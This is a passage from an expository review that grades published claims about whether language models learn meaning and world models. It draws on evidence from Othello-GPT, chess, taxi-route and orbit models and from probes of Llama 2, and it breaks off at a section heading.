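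Even if the octopus knew exactly how colours relate to one another, it would not know which one is red. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) used GPT-3 to test how much more information it would need. They gave GPT-3 small grids, written out as text, each with one marked cell and a word such as "left" that described its position. Then they asked about words for which they had given no example, such as "right". The largest GPT-3 model could often answer correctly, but smaller models struggled. GPT-3 might have already read descriptions of such grids, so the researchers also rotated all the directions, which changed what each word referred to but preserved the relations between the words. GPT-3 still coped, but it did much worse when they assigned the words to directions at random, which destroys those relations.

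GPT-3 therefore seems to have learned from text how the direction words relate to each other, and to have needed only a handful of examples to match them to positions. The evidence is only behavioural, and the "world" was itself made of characters. But if the result carries over to real objects, the octopus lacks only a few examples of words paired with objects, a much smaller gap than the story suggests.

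Charles Jin and Martin Rinard (2023) studied a model trained to predict the text of more than a million programs that steer a robot around a grid. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote met their specifications. A linear probe could read the robot's situation from the model's activations, although the training text never described that situation after each step. To check whether the probe was computing the robot's moves itself, the researchers changed what the instructions meant, for example by treating "turn right" as "move", and trained new probes to read the robot's situation under the altered rules. These probes did worse. That suggests the activations held the original meanings, since a probe that computed the moves itself could have learned either set of rules.

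The study falls just outside Bender and Koller's argument, although enthusiasts have cited it as a refutation, because each program in the training text came with example inputs and expected outputs, which are what unit tests contain. The study does count against the idea that learning to predict text yields only surface patterns.

### "Stochastic parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, made that idea famous, though the paper is mostly about the social and environmental harms of large models. One passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". According to another, the text it produces is not grounded in "communicative intent, any model of the world" or any model of the reader's mind. The paper relies on Bender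 and Koller for the argument behind these statements.

Critics treated the passage as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. In May 2026 Bender replied that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. In a post the same year, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, wrote that whole AI systems, unlike the language models inside them, are not stochastic parrots. She explained that a model uses learned representations to produce short stretches of text that are likely to come next, rather than playing back its training text verbatim. She said the phrase was also meant to discourage people from treating the models as human.

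Even if the phrase is a description, evidence can count against it, because descriptions can be inaccurate. If it describes how developers train the models, it is accurate but explains little about what the trained network computes. If it describes the network, then "haphazardly" and the denial of any model of the world are claims about the network's inner workings. Mitchell's version is more careful, but the grade below is for the original.

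The critics' best answer to Bender is that the phrase "stochastic parrot" combines several claims. People have used it to say that models are only long chains of word statistics, that they do not reason, that their abilities collapse on unfamiliar problems, that nothing connects their words to the world, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they write. Evidence can refute the first claim and bears on the next two. No experiment on activations will settle the claim about responsibility, because it concerns the social role that people are willing to give a machine. Both defenders and critics of the phrase can switch between these claims without noticing.

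If written moves count as text, Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that no system trained only on text has any model of the world. It is a small network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello.

### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, made a similar claim about a single model, which makes it easier to check. They published six prompts that GPT-3 continued badly. In one, someone with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 sent a lawyer with stained trousers to court in a bathing suit. They concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more" and that it does something like cutting and pasting.

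The six failures came from a larger set of 157 tests, in which GPT-3 succeeded 71 times, failed 70 times and gave 16 flawed answers. The two had written the prompts to be difficult. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so they first tried the prompts on a game running on a version of it and threw out those the game handled sensibly. The results therefore don't show how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use, but they do show that it made mistakes no adult would make.

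Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried the six prompts on a newer version. In *My Bet* (2022), he counted four clearly right answers, half a point for the lawyer prompt and one plain failure, and predicted that larger models would keep fixing such mistakes. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only the failures can find improvement but never decline. They ran 80 of their prompts on the newer version and found 40 successes, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. GPT-3 had got worse at one of them. In 2020 it answered correctly that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven frogs, but in 2022 it answered five.

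They were right about Alexander's method, but their own marking was strict. In one test question, a person in a restaurant has no spoon for the soup, and GPT-3 suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, a fork or a straw. They marked this as a failure because of the fork. They also acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer, which the scores of 50% and 45% do not show.

Their verdict that GPT-3 was unreliable about everyday situations was correct, and their own retest supports it, but their explanation was wrong. A system that only pasted together variations on text it had seen would not have added three-digit numbers missing from its training data, or applied a compass rotation to new direction words. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so this judgement rests on the model's behaviour.

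### What post-training changes

In 2022 Alexander, like Davis and Marcus, used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, so strictly speaking its results don't bear on an argument about text prediction alone.

Nearly every model that the public now uses was trained on more than bare text. Gyges points out that developers also train them on images, on human ratings of their answers, and on whether the code they write passes its tests. Training on test results provides the partial grounding that Bender and Koller described, on a scale they did not imagine. Human ratings are close to another of their examples, conversations marked as successful or not. Taken literally, then, their paper implies that these models could have learned some meaning. Gyges concludes that either Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on bare text, and has little bearing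 on current products, or people are applying it to products that its premises exclude.

The paper takes the first option, which limits the claim to systems trained only on text. That is a respectable position, because a theorist may want to know what text alone can teach, whatever the industry does next. But a sceptic who takes it can't cite the paper to show that the latest chatbot understands nothing. For this narrower claim, the useful evidence comes from models without post-training, such as the four that did the sums in *Modular Arithmetic*.

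### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky's objection to language models does not depend on meaning. Linguists in his tradition hold that children can acquire only certain kinds of language. In their view, a rule that depends on how words group into phrases is possible, but one that depends on counting words is not. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that the models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Other linguists argued in 2024 that a model can produce impossible languages "just as well as (if not better than)" natural ones.

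Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, noticed that these authors cited only one experiment, on an older kind of network. The team trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it, with five training runs for each. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, others reversed all or part of it, and others changed how verbs work. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure means better learning.

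English was always the easiest to learn. Random shuffles were the hardest, which is unsurprising because a random order can't be predicted, and few linguists would have chosen them as a test. Shuffles within groups of three words were much easier, and the reversed versions came fairly close to English. The differences in perplexity were very small for the verb rules, which are the ones linguists care about.

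So the team examined the verb rules more closely. In the version most like English, a marker for singular or plural came directly after the verb, as in "They clean PLURAL his messy old shelves". In the counting version it came four words later: "They clean his messy old shelves PLURAL". The researchers measured the model's surprisal at the marker,

S = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability the model gave it. A marker that the model considers a coin toss has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1 in 16 has a surprisal of 4. Surprisal was lowest when the marker followed the verb directly. GPT-2 did learn the counting rules, but less well, and it found it easier to count tokens than words, which no human speaker would.

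They also patched activations from sentences with plural subjects into sentences with singular ones. This made the models prefer the plural marker, and it worked at matching places in all of them. The networks had thus learned to carry the subject's number forward to the marker in the same way under both kinds of rule, though they learned to do so sooner under the natural one.

Later results disagree with one another:

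- *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supports Kallini and colleagues. A small GPT-2 reached a loss, or average prediction error, of 0.83 on natural language, against 1.63 and 1.81 on two impossible versions. But it used one training run for each, and its reversed language was the hardest, whereas Kallini and colleagues had found reversal fairly easy.
- *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 on many languages and altered versions of each, and concluded that the models fail to tell the possible from the impossible.
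- *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It also reports an objection by the linguist Tim Hunter, who found a confound in the original design. Comparing a counting rule with a marker next to the verb does not show how a model treats a counting rule and a rule based on phrases.

The claim that models learn impossible languages just as well as possible ones is wrong for many of the languages tested. But GPT-2 can learn counting rules, and its preferences do not reliably match the distinction linguists draw between possible and impossible languages. Most of these experiments used small versions of GPT-2, so they provide little evidence about the models Chomsky was writing about. Linguists also disagree about which languages are impossible, so any verdict is provisional.

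### Grades

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Form alone gives no way to learn meaning (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Not testable as stated | They never said what success would show that a system had learned meaning. They suggested that even excellent translation might not require it. |
| No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Failed | GPT-3 could add in 2020, and later models did so almost perfectly without instruction tuning. |
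| Models stitch text together haphazardly, with no model of the world (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) | Failed | Networks trained only on prediction have formed structured representations. The separate denial of communicative intent is not testable. |
| GPT-3 is unreliable about everyday situations (Marcus and Davis, 2020) | Held | It failed many of their tests in 2020 and again in 2022. |
| GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing more (Marcus and Davis, 2020) | Failed | It solved sums that were absent from its training data and extended direction words to new cases. |
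| Models cannot tell possible from impossible languages (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Held in part | They learn many impossible languages less well, but do not reliably separate the two kinds. |
| For some languages, no learner can fully recover meaning from assertions (Merrill and colleagues, 2021) | Held | It is a theorem, though about perfect recovery by an idealised learner. |
| Models probably capture important aspects of meaning (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) | Held | Relations between colours and between directions survive in text-only models. The grade depends on their definition of meaning, which sets a lower bar than Bender and Koller's. |

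## Do models trained on game moves or routes learn the world behind them?

Nobody can write down the complete state of the world that a novel or a news report describes, so it is hard to check whether a language model keeps track of it. For a board game, a short program can work out from a list of moves where every piece stands, and researchers can compare the result with the activations of a network trained only on the moves. Much of the argument about world models since 2022 has therefore concerned networks trained on Othello, chess, taxi routes or planetary orbits. Most of them have the same design as GPT-2 and learn by predicting the next token, but their tokens are moves or positions instead of words.

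### An exact definition

The idea that a simple rule should read the state of the world off a network's activations has an exact form. In slightly simplified symbols, Li and colleagues require that

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w).

For Othello, w is a game in progress and α turns it into a list of moves. The function f is the network up to some layer, and g is a simple function of the activations, usually a linear probe. The function φ turns the game into a picture of the board. If the output of g matches that picture, at least approximately, the activations contain a model of the board.

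The model counts as learned only if no function as simple as g could compute the same information directly from the list of moves. In Othello, this excludes information about which squares are occupied, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there and a linear function of the moves can therefore compute it. Such a function can't compute the discs' colours, because those change during the game.

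### Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 40, but the list of moves does not record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can move to, and nothing in its input indicated that the squares formed a grid. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 human championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an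 untrained network.

Memorised games can't explain the low error rate. The team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The team then used probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The team concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way".

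To test whether Othello-GPT used this representation, the researchers changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal move, so this is about one wrong prediction in every 17 positions. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average after editing was even lower, at 0.06 errors. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from the board representation.

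### Mine and yours

The conclusion about nonlinearity didn't last. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a 2023 write-up of a personal project, Nanda reported that the network labels discs as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

A little algebra shows why this defeated the linear probes. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

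c = m × p.

A linear probe can add numbers in different proportions but can't multiply them, so it can read m but not c. A small neural network can manage the multiplication. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes:

| Probe | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 75.0% |
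| Small neural network, black or white | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 99.6% |

Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time. The new labels also made editing easier, since adding a single direction to the activations changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, about as well as the older, more elaborate method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same probe accuracies. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven different language models trained on Othello learned similar features of the board.

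It is less clear how the network works out the board. Nanda and colleagues expected it to compute the board in one layer and the legal moves in a later one. But from about the middle of the game, it often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

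Researchers who examined the network further in 2024 found that it seemed to compute the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares. An invented example is, "If someone has just played A4, and B4 holds an opposing disc and C4 a friendly one, flip B4." The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned one compact procedure. A board assembled from hundreds of partial rules is still a world model under the definition above, which doesn't restrict how the network arrives at it. But partial rules can leave some positions uncovered, and a network might fail badly on those.

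### Chess

Adam Karvonen (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in records of chess games played by humans. Linear probes could read the board from the networks' activations, and editing this internal board changed the moves the networks made. The networks also represented the players' skill, which helps with prediction because weak and strong players make different moves. When Karvonen added the direction for high skill to the activations, the network's win rate rose by up to 2.6 times.

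In the same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, looks ahead. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the program's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and disrupting activations on the squares involved in future moves impaired its choice of move to an unusual degree. This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but Leela isn't a language model. It receives the board directly and is trained to win. The result shows that this type of network can look ahead, but not that it would learn to do so by predicting text.

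### A taxi driver with an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked for more than a readable board. On their definition, a model has recovered a world if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q,

L_model(s) = L_world(q).

L_world(q) is the set of all continuations possible from state q, and L_model(s) is the set the model could generate after sequence s. The standard is that these sets match whenever s leads to q, and a model provably meets it if its possible next tokens are always exactly the legal ones. But a model that is nearly right about next tokens may still fall far short of the standard. For example, a version of Connect Four could have seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, with play continuing until the board is full. Columns would rarely fill up until near the end, so a program that picked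 a column at random and ignored the board would make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

Their tests therefore use longer continuations. For the compression test, they take two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The model fails if it accepts any sampled continuation after one sequence but not the other. For the distinction test, they take sequences that lead to different states and measure the model's recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real differences between the states' continuations that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

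They applied the tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan, a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A network that had learned from shortest routes did remarkably well on new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could read its current intersection 91% of the time. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing its chosen turn with another legal one. They ran the same tests on the two original versions of Othello-GPT:

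| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-route network's routes. The map contained roads that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors alone did not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan.

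The best-known version of Othello-GPT, trained on random games, passes this study's tests almost perfectly, though people often cite the study against it. The difference between it and the models that did worse seems to lie largely in the training data. A model trained only on shortest routes gets no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, and tournament players rarely make the strange moves that random play produces. The compression test is also very strict. It treats a continuation as acceptable only if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%, so a small change in the probability of a legal but foolish move can count as a failure. This strictness can't explain the results with detours, where the networks made impossible moves.

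The training objective matters too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several tokens ahead, but this alone sometimes created new errors. Because C and D both lead to E, a small model that learned the paths A–C–E and B–D–E also strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D. Adding a penalty that tied the predictions to the network's later activations made its Manhattan routes more reliable and more robust to disturbances.

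### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the question from what a network represents to what it falls back on when it learns something new. They train a network further on many small, invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. For example, each Othello board might receive a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should then give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. If m(x) is the retrained network's answer for input x and φ(x) is the true state, the scores are, before rescaling,

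respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′))
distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Their main example was a network trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but its answers on the new tasks did not follow the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law when the researchers ran it on predictions from a simple method with access to the true state.

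Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the orbits were turned into tokens. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so neighbouring positions started out no more related than two random words. Even after training, the network's map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Liu's team instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

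With 100 past positions as input, these networks still didn't settle on forces. A linear probe could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but force less well (about 0.9). When the team limited the input to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probe could read force with an R² of about 0.999. Kepler described the elliptical orbits that Newton later explained, so the first network resembles Kepler and the second Newton. The Kepler-like network also made better long-range predictions, so it did not need Newton's law to predict well. This evidence comes only from probes, and nobody edited the networks' internal representation of force to test whether the predicted orbits changed.

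The orbit result therefore shows only that the network hadn't learned the model physicists prefer, not that it had no model of its world. In the same study, training on Othello games did not improve a network's score for respecting the board (0.71 before and 0.70 after) and lowered its score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained network tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Yet when Vafa and colleagues taught it to judge which player had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a network that hadn't trained on games. Training on games had evidently taught it a good deal about the board, even though it didn't rely on the board for arbitrary labels.

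### Forcing an illegal move

The harshest test so far comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if, after every legal sequence s that leaves a legal move available,

m(s) ∈ W(s),

where m(s) is the move the model chooses and W(s) is the set of legal moves. This doesn't require the model to consider every legal move possible, and it needs no probability threshold, but a single illegal move disproves it.

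Researchers trained 24 chess models and played against them with programs designed to force an illegal move. The most effective program chose, at each turn, the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against an ordinary next-token model trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67%. Each of the 24 models could be made to play an illegal move, so none was sound. Training on human games gave better protection against the random opponent, which succeeded in only 11% of games against a model trained on 16 million human games.

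Balogh and Jelasity also tried steering play towards positions where a probe misread the board. If the models relied on the board that the probe read, this attack should have worked well. It succeeded 54% of the time against the model trained on 10 million random games, less often than random moves did. They concluded that the board read by the probe had no causal role in most of their models.

That challenges Karvonen's result but does not directly contradict it. Their probes read the last layer, where a network may already have turned the board into a choice of move. In Othello-GPT, the board is harder to read from the last layer than from the one before it. Soundness is also a demanding standard for a world model. Someone playing chess blindfolded may forget a bishop and attempt an illegal move, yet still have a picture of the board.

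### From board games to ordinary text

In August 2023 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, discussed Othello-GPT in his newsletter, *The Batch*. He found the experiment compelling evidence that large language models build models of the world. He accepted that there was no scientific test for understanding, but he was comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent.

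Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a world model. Millière and Buckner also correctly wrote in 2024 that the edits confirmed that the board representation has a causal role. But neither point shows what a model trained on ordinary text has learned. Othello has 64 squares, and the moves determine the board completely. A passage of text leaves most of the situation unstated, may be false, and can often be continued plausibly by someone who has lost track of the details. People also write for a purpose, which makes ordinary text more like championship games or shortest routes than random play, and the networks trained on purposeful data did worse on the Manhattan and Othello tests.

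The failures don't necessarily carry over to general language models either, because a network trained only on taxi directions has no street names, maps or descriptions to correct its mistakes. Researchers have run some small tests on general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated. It solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. Their later study asked OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to fill in missing values of gravitational force for five solar systems. Most of the predictions were poor, although the prompt never mentioned that the values were forces. Both tests measured only behaviour, and newer models have since replaced all four models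 tested.

Ng's evidence therefore supports part of his reasoning. The experiment showed that predicting sequences can produce a world model, but he applied this result to much larger systems that it had not examined. His conclusion is harder to grade, because almost any successful model could count as understanding the world "to some extent".

### Grades

Jenner's claim is not in the table because Leela is not a language model.

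| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves (Li and colleagues, 2022) | Held | Edits changed its moves as predicted, even on impossible boards, and other researchers confirmed the result. |
| That representation is essentially nonlinear (Li and colleagues, 2022) | Failed | A linear probe reads it with 99.6% accuracy once the labels are "mine" and "yours". |
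| Othello-GPT represents the board linearly (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) | Held | Adding one direction to the activations changes a disc's owner and the legal moves that follow. |
| Othello-GPT shows that large language models build world models (Ng, 2023) | Held in part | It shows that next-token prediction can produce one, but not that models trained on ordinary text have one. |
| Large language models understand the world to some extent (Ng, 2023) | Not testable as stated | He set no level of understanding that a model could fail to reach. |
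| Chess models trained on human games represent the board and use it (Karvonen, 2024) | Held | Probes and edits support it for his own models. Tests in 2026 cast doubt on whether it applies to chess models in general. |
| A model can perform impressively with an incoherent world model (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) | Held | The shortest-route taxi network found optimal routes but broke down after a few detours. |

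## Do models trained on ordinary text represent places, times and situations?

Ordinary text leaves much unstated. In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He said that no text explains this, so even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text.

Two other leading researchers took the opposite view in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News in October that "to predict the next word, you have to understand the sentences". He said of the chatbots, "These things do understand." In another interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey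 Hinton*, he said that doing auto-complete properly requires understanding how the world works.

None of the three had based these claims on findings from inside a model. The same October, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported findings from inside Llama 2, a family of models whose weights Meta had made public. The paper concluded that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

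### A map inside Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark wanted to know whether language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics or something more coherent that reflects the real world. They took the question literally and tried to extract a map. They collected names of places, people, works and events, ran each name through versions of Llama 2 that had no post-training, and saved the activation for the name's last token at every layer. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date:

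minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A is the activation for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and W holds the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names left out of their training, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

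| Names | Number | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

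The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks did hardly any better than linear probes, so the information seems to be available in linear form. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that Llama 2 might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe might learn where the countries are. That could still produce a high R². For example, Oslo, Tromsø, Cairo and Aswan are at latitudes of about 60, 70, 30 and 24 degrees. A probe that assigns 65 to everything in Norway and 27 to everything in Egypt makes squared errors of 25, 25, 9 and 9, a total of 68. Always guessing the average, 46, gives a total of 1,512. The probe therefore has an R² of 1 − 68/1,512, or about 0.96, even though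 it puts Oslo and Tromsø at the same latitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with all the places in one country left out, then tested them on that country. For each missing place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. For the 70B model, this share was 7% when the probe was trained on the country and 16% when it wasn't, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location, because it might instead have features for larger regions that cross borders. For historical figures, leaving out whole centuries raised the same measure only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

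They also looked for signs that the model uses the information. In the 7B model, they found a unit whose activity tracked release dates. Fixing that activity at different levels changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book when it completed phrases such as "was written in 19". They also switched off two units that tracked location, one at a time, and listed the ten passages in which the model's predictions worsened most. For one unit, many of the passages were ones where the model had to predict the word "Europe". For the other, all ten were about climate, so that unit may respond to climate, which varies with latitude, rather than to location.

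These experiments cover only a few units and prompts. Nobody changed a city's position in the model's internal map and checked whether the model's statements about the city's neighbours or time zone changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that the representations underlie a fuller causal model of the world.

### How much of the map is in word statistics

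*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much of the map a probe could find without any of Llama's processing. The study reused the worldwide places and historical figures, the same kind of probe, and the same split between training and test names, but replaced Llama's activations with static word embeddings averaged over the words in each name.

The averages contain no record of word order, yet probes on them scored between 0.42 and 0.59, depending on the embeddings and the property. On the names that one set of embeddings covered, Llama 2 7B scored 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Static embeddings do so well partly because the words associated with a place, taken together, narrow down its region. The embeddings of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places are closer to the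 names of American universities, and those of southern places are closer to "dengue".

A single word can also belong to many places, and an average over "New" and "London" doesn't identify the town in Connecticut. Barenholtz therefore tried a second kind of static vector, which belongs to one Wikipedia article and reflects the words around links to it. On the names that have such a vector, which are easier for every method, the results were:

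| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static word embeddings (fastText) | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Static vectors for identified entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B, a smaller language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
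| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia on places and come very close to Llama 2 on dates. They have an unfair advantage, because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place or person, while a language model has to infer it from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do most of the test names. Still, the results show that fixed word associations can produce most of the probe's success once the identity is known.

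Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same R² for places, even though Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² gives great weight to large errors, so Pythia's estimates must usually be much closer than the entity vectors' but occasionally be very far off.

### Countries, centuries and what lies within them

Barenholtz then tested the worry about countries with a predictor that was given only each place's true country and always output that country's average position. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A predictor given only the century in which a person died scored almost exactly 1. Most of Llama's lead over static embeddings therefore came from sorting names into the right country or century.

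Llama 2's lead over GloVe was smaller within countries, where the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Neither could put people from the same century in chronological order, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.05. Barenholtz argues that a real map or timeline should help most with this finer ordering, and that language models show the least advantage there.

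In the same study, Barenholtz subtracted everything that a linear function of the country could predict from the activations, then trained new probes on what was left. Their within-country correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much higher than the worldwide probe's. Llama 2 evidently holds more detail about locations within countries than the worldwide probe recovered, presumably because that probe gained more by telling countries apart. Also subtracting what static embeddings could predict reduced the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores of 0.80 and 0.86 for places in the United States also suggest that the model holds such detail, although knowing the state may account for much of those scores, just as knowing the country does worldwide. Barenholtz did not test static embeddings on the American places.

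When Barenholtz left whole continents out of training, every method failed. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. With the Americas missing, its median error in longitude was about 150 degrees. This is a severe test for a linear probe, which had to extrapolate from hardly any examples that far west. A model could have a coherent map in its own coordinates and still fail it. But a probe's success on places from familiar continents doesn't rule out that the model only sorts places by region. With long periods of history left out, Llama scored 0.19, GloVe −0.11 and the entity vectors −0.27. Llama's advantage there is small, but it appears on a task where the entity vectors had seemed almost as good.

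Barenholtz concludes only that accurate probes can't show that language models have world models, not that the models lack them. The study covers neither causal evidence nor any model larger than Llama 2 7B. The best causal evidence about geography remains Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California inside Claude. It shows that the model used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but it doesn't show that the model represents the coordinates of either place.

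### Following beakers and keys

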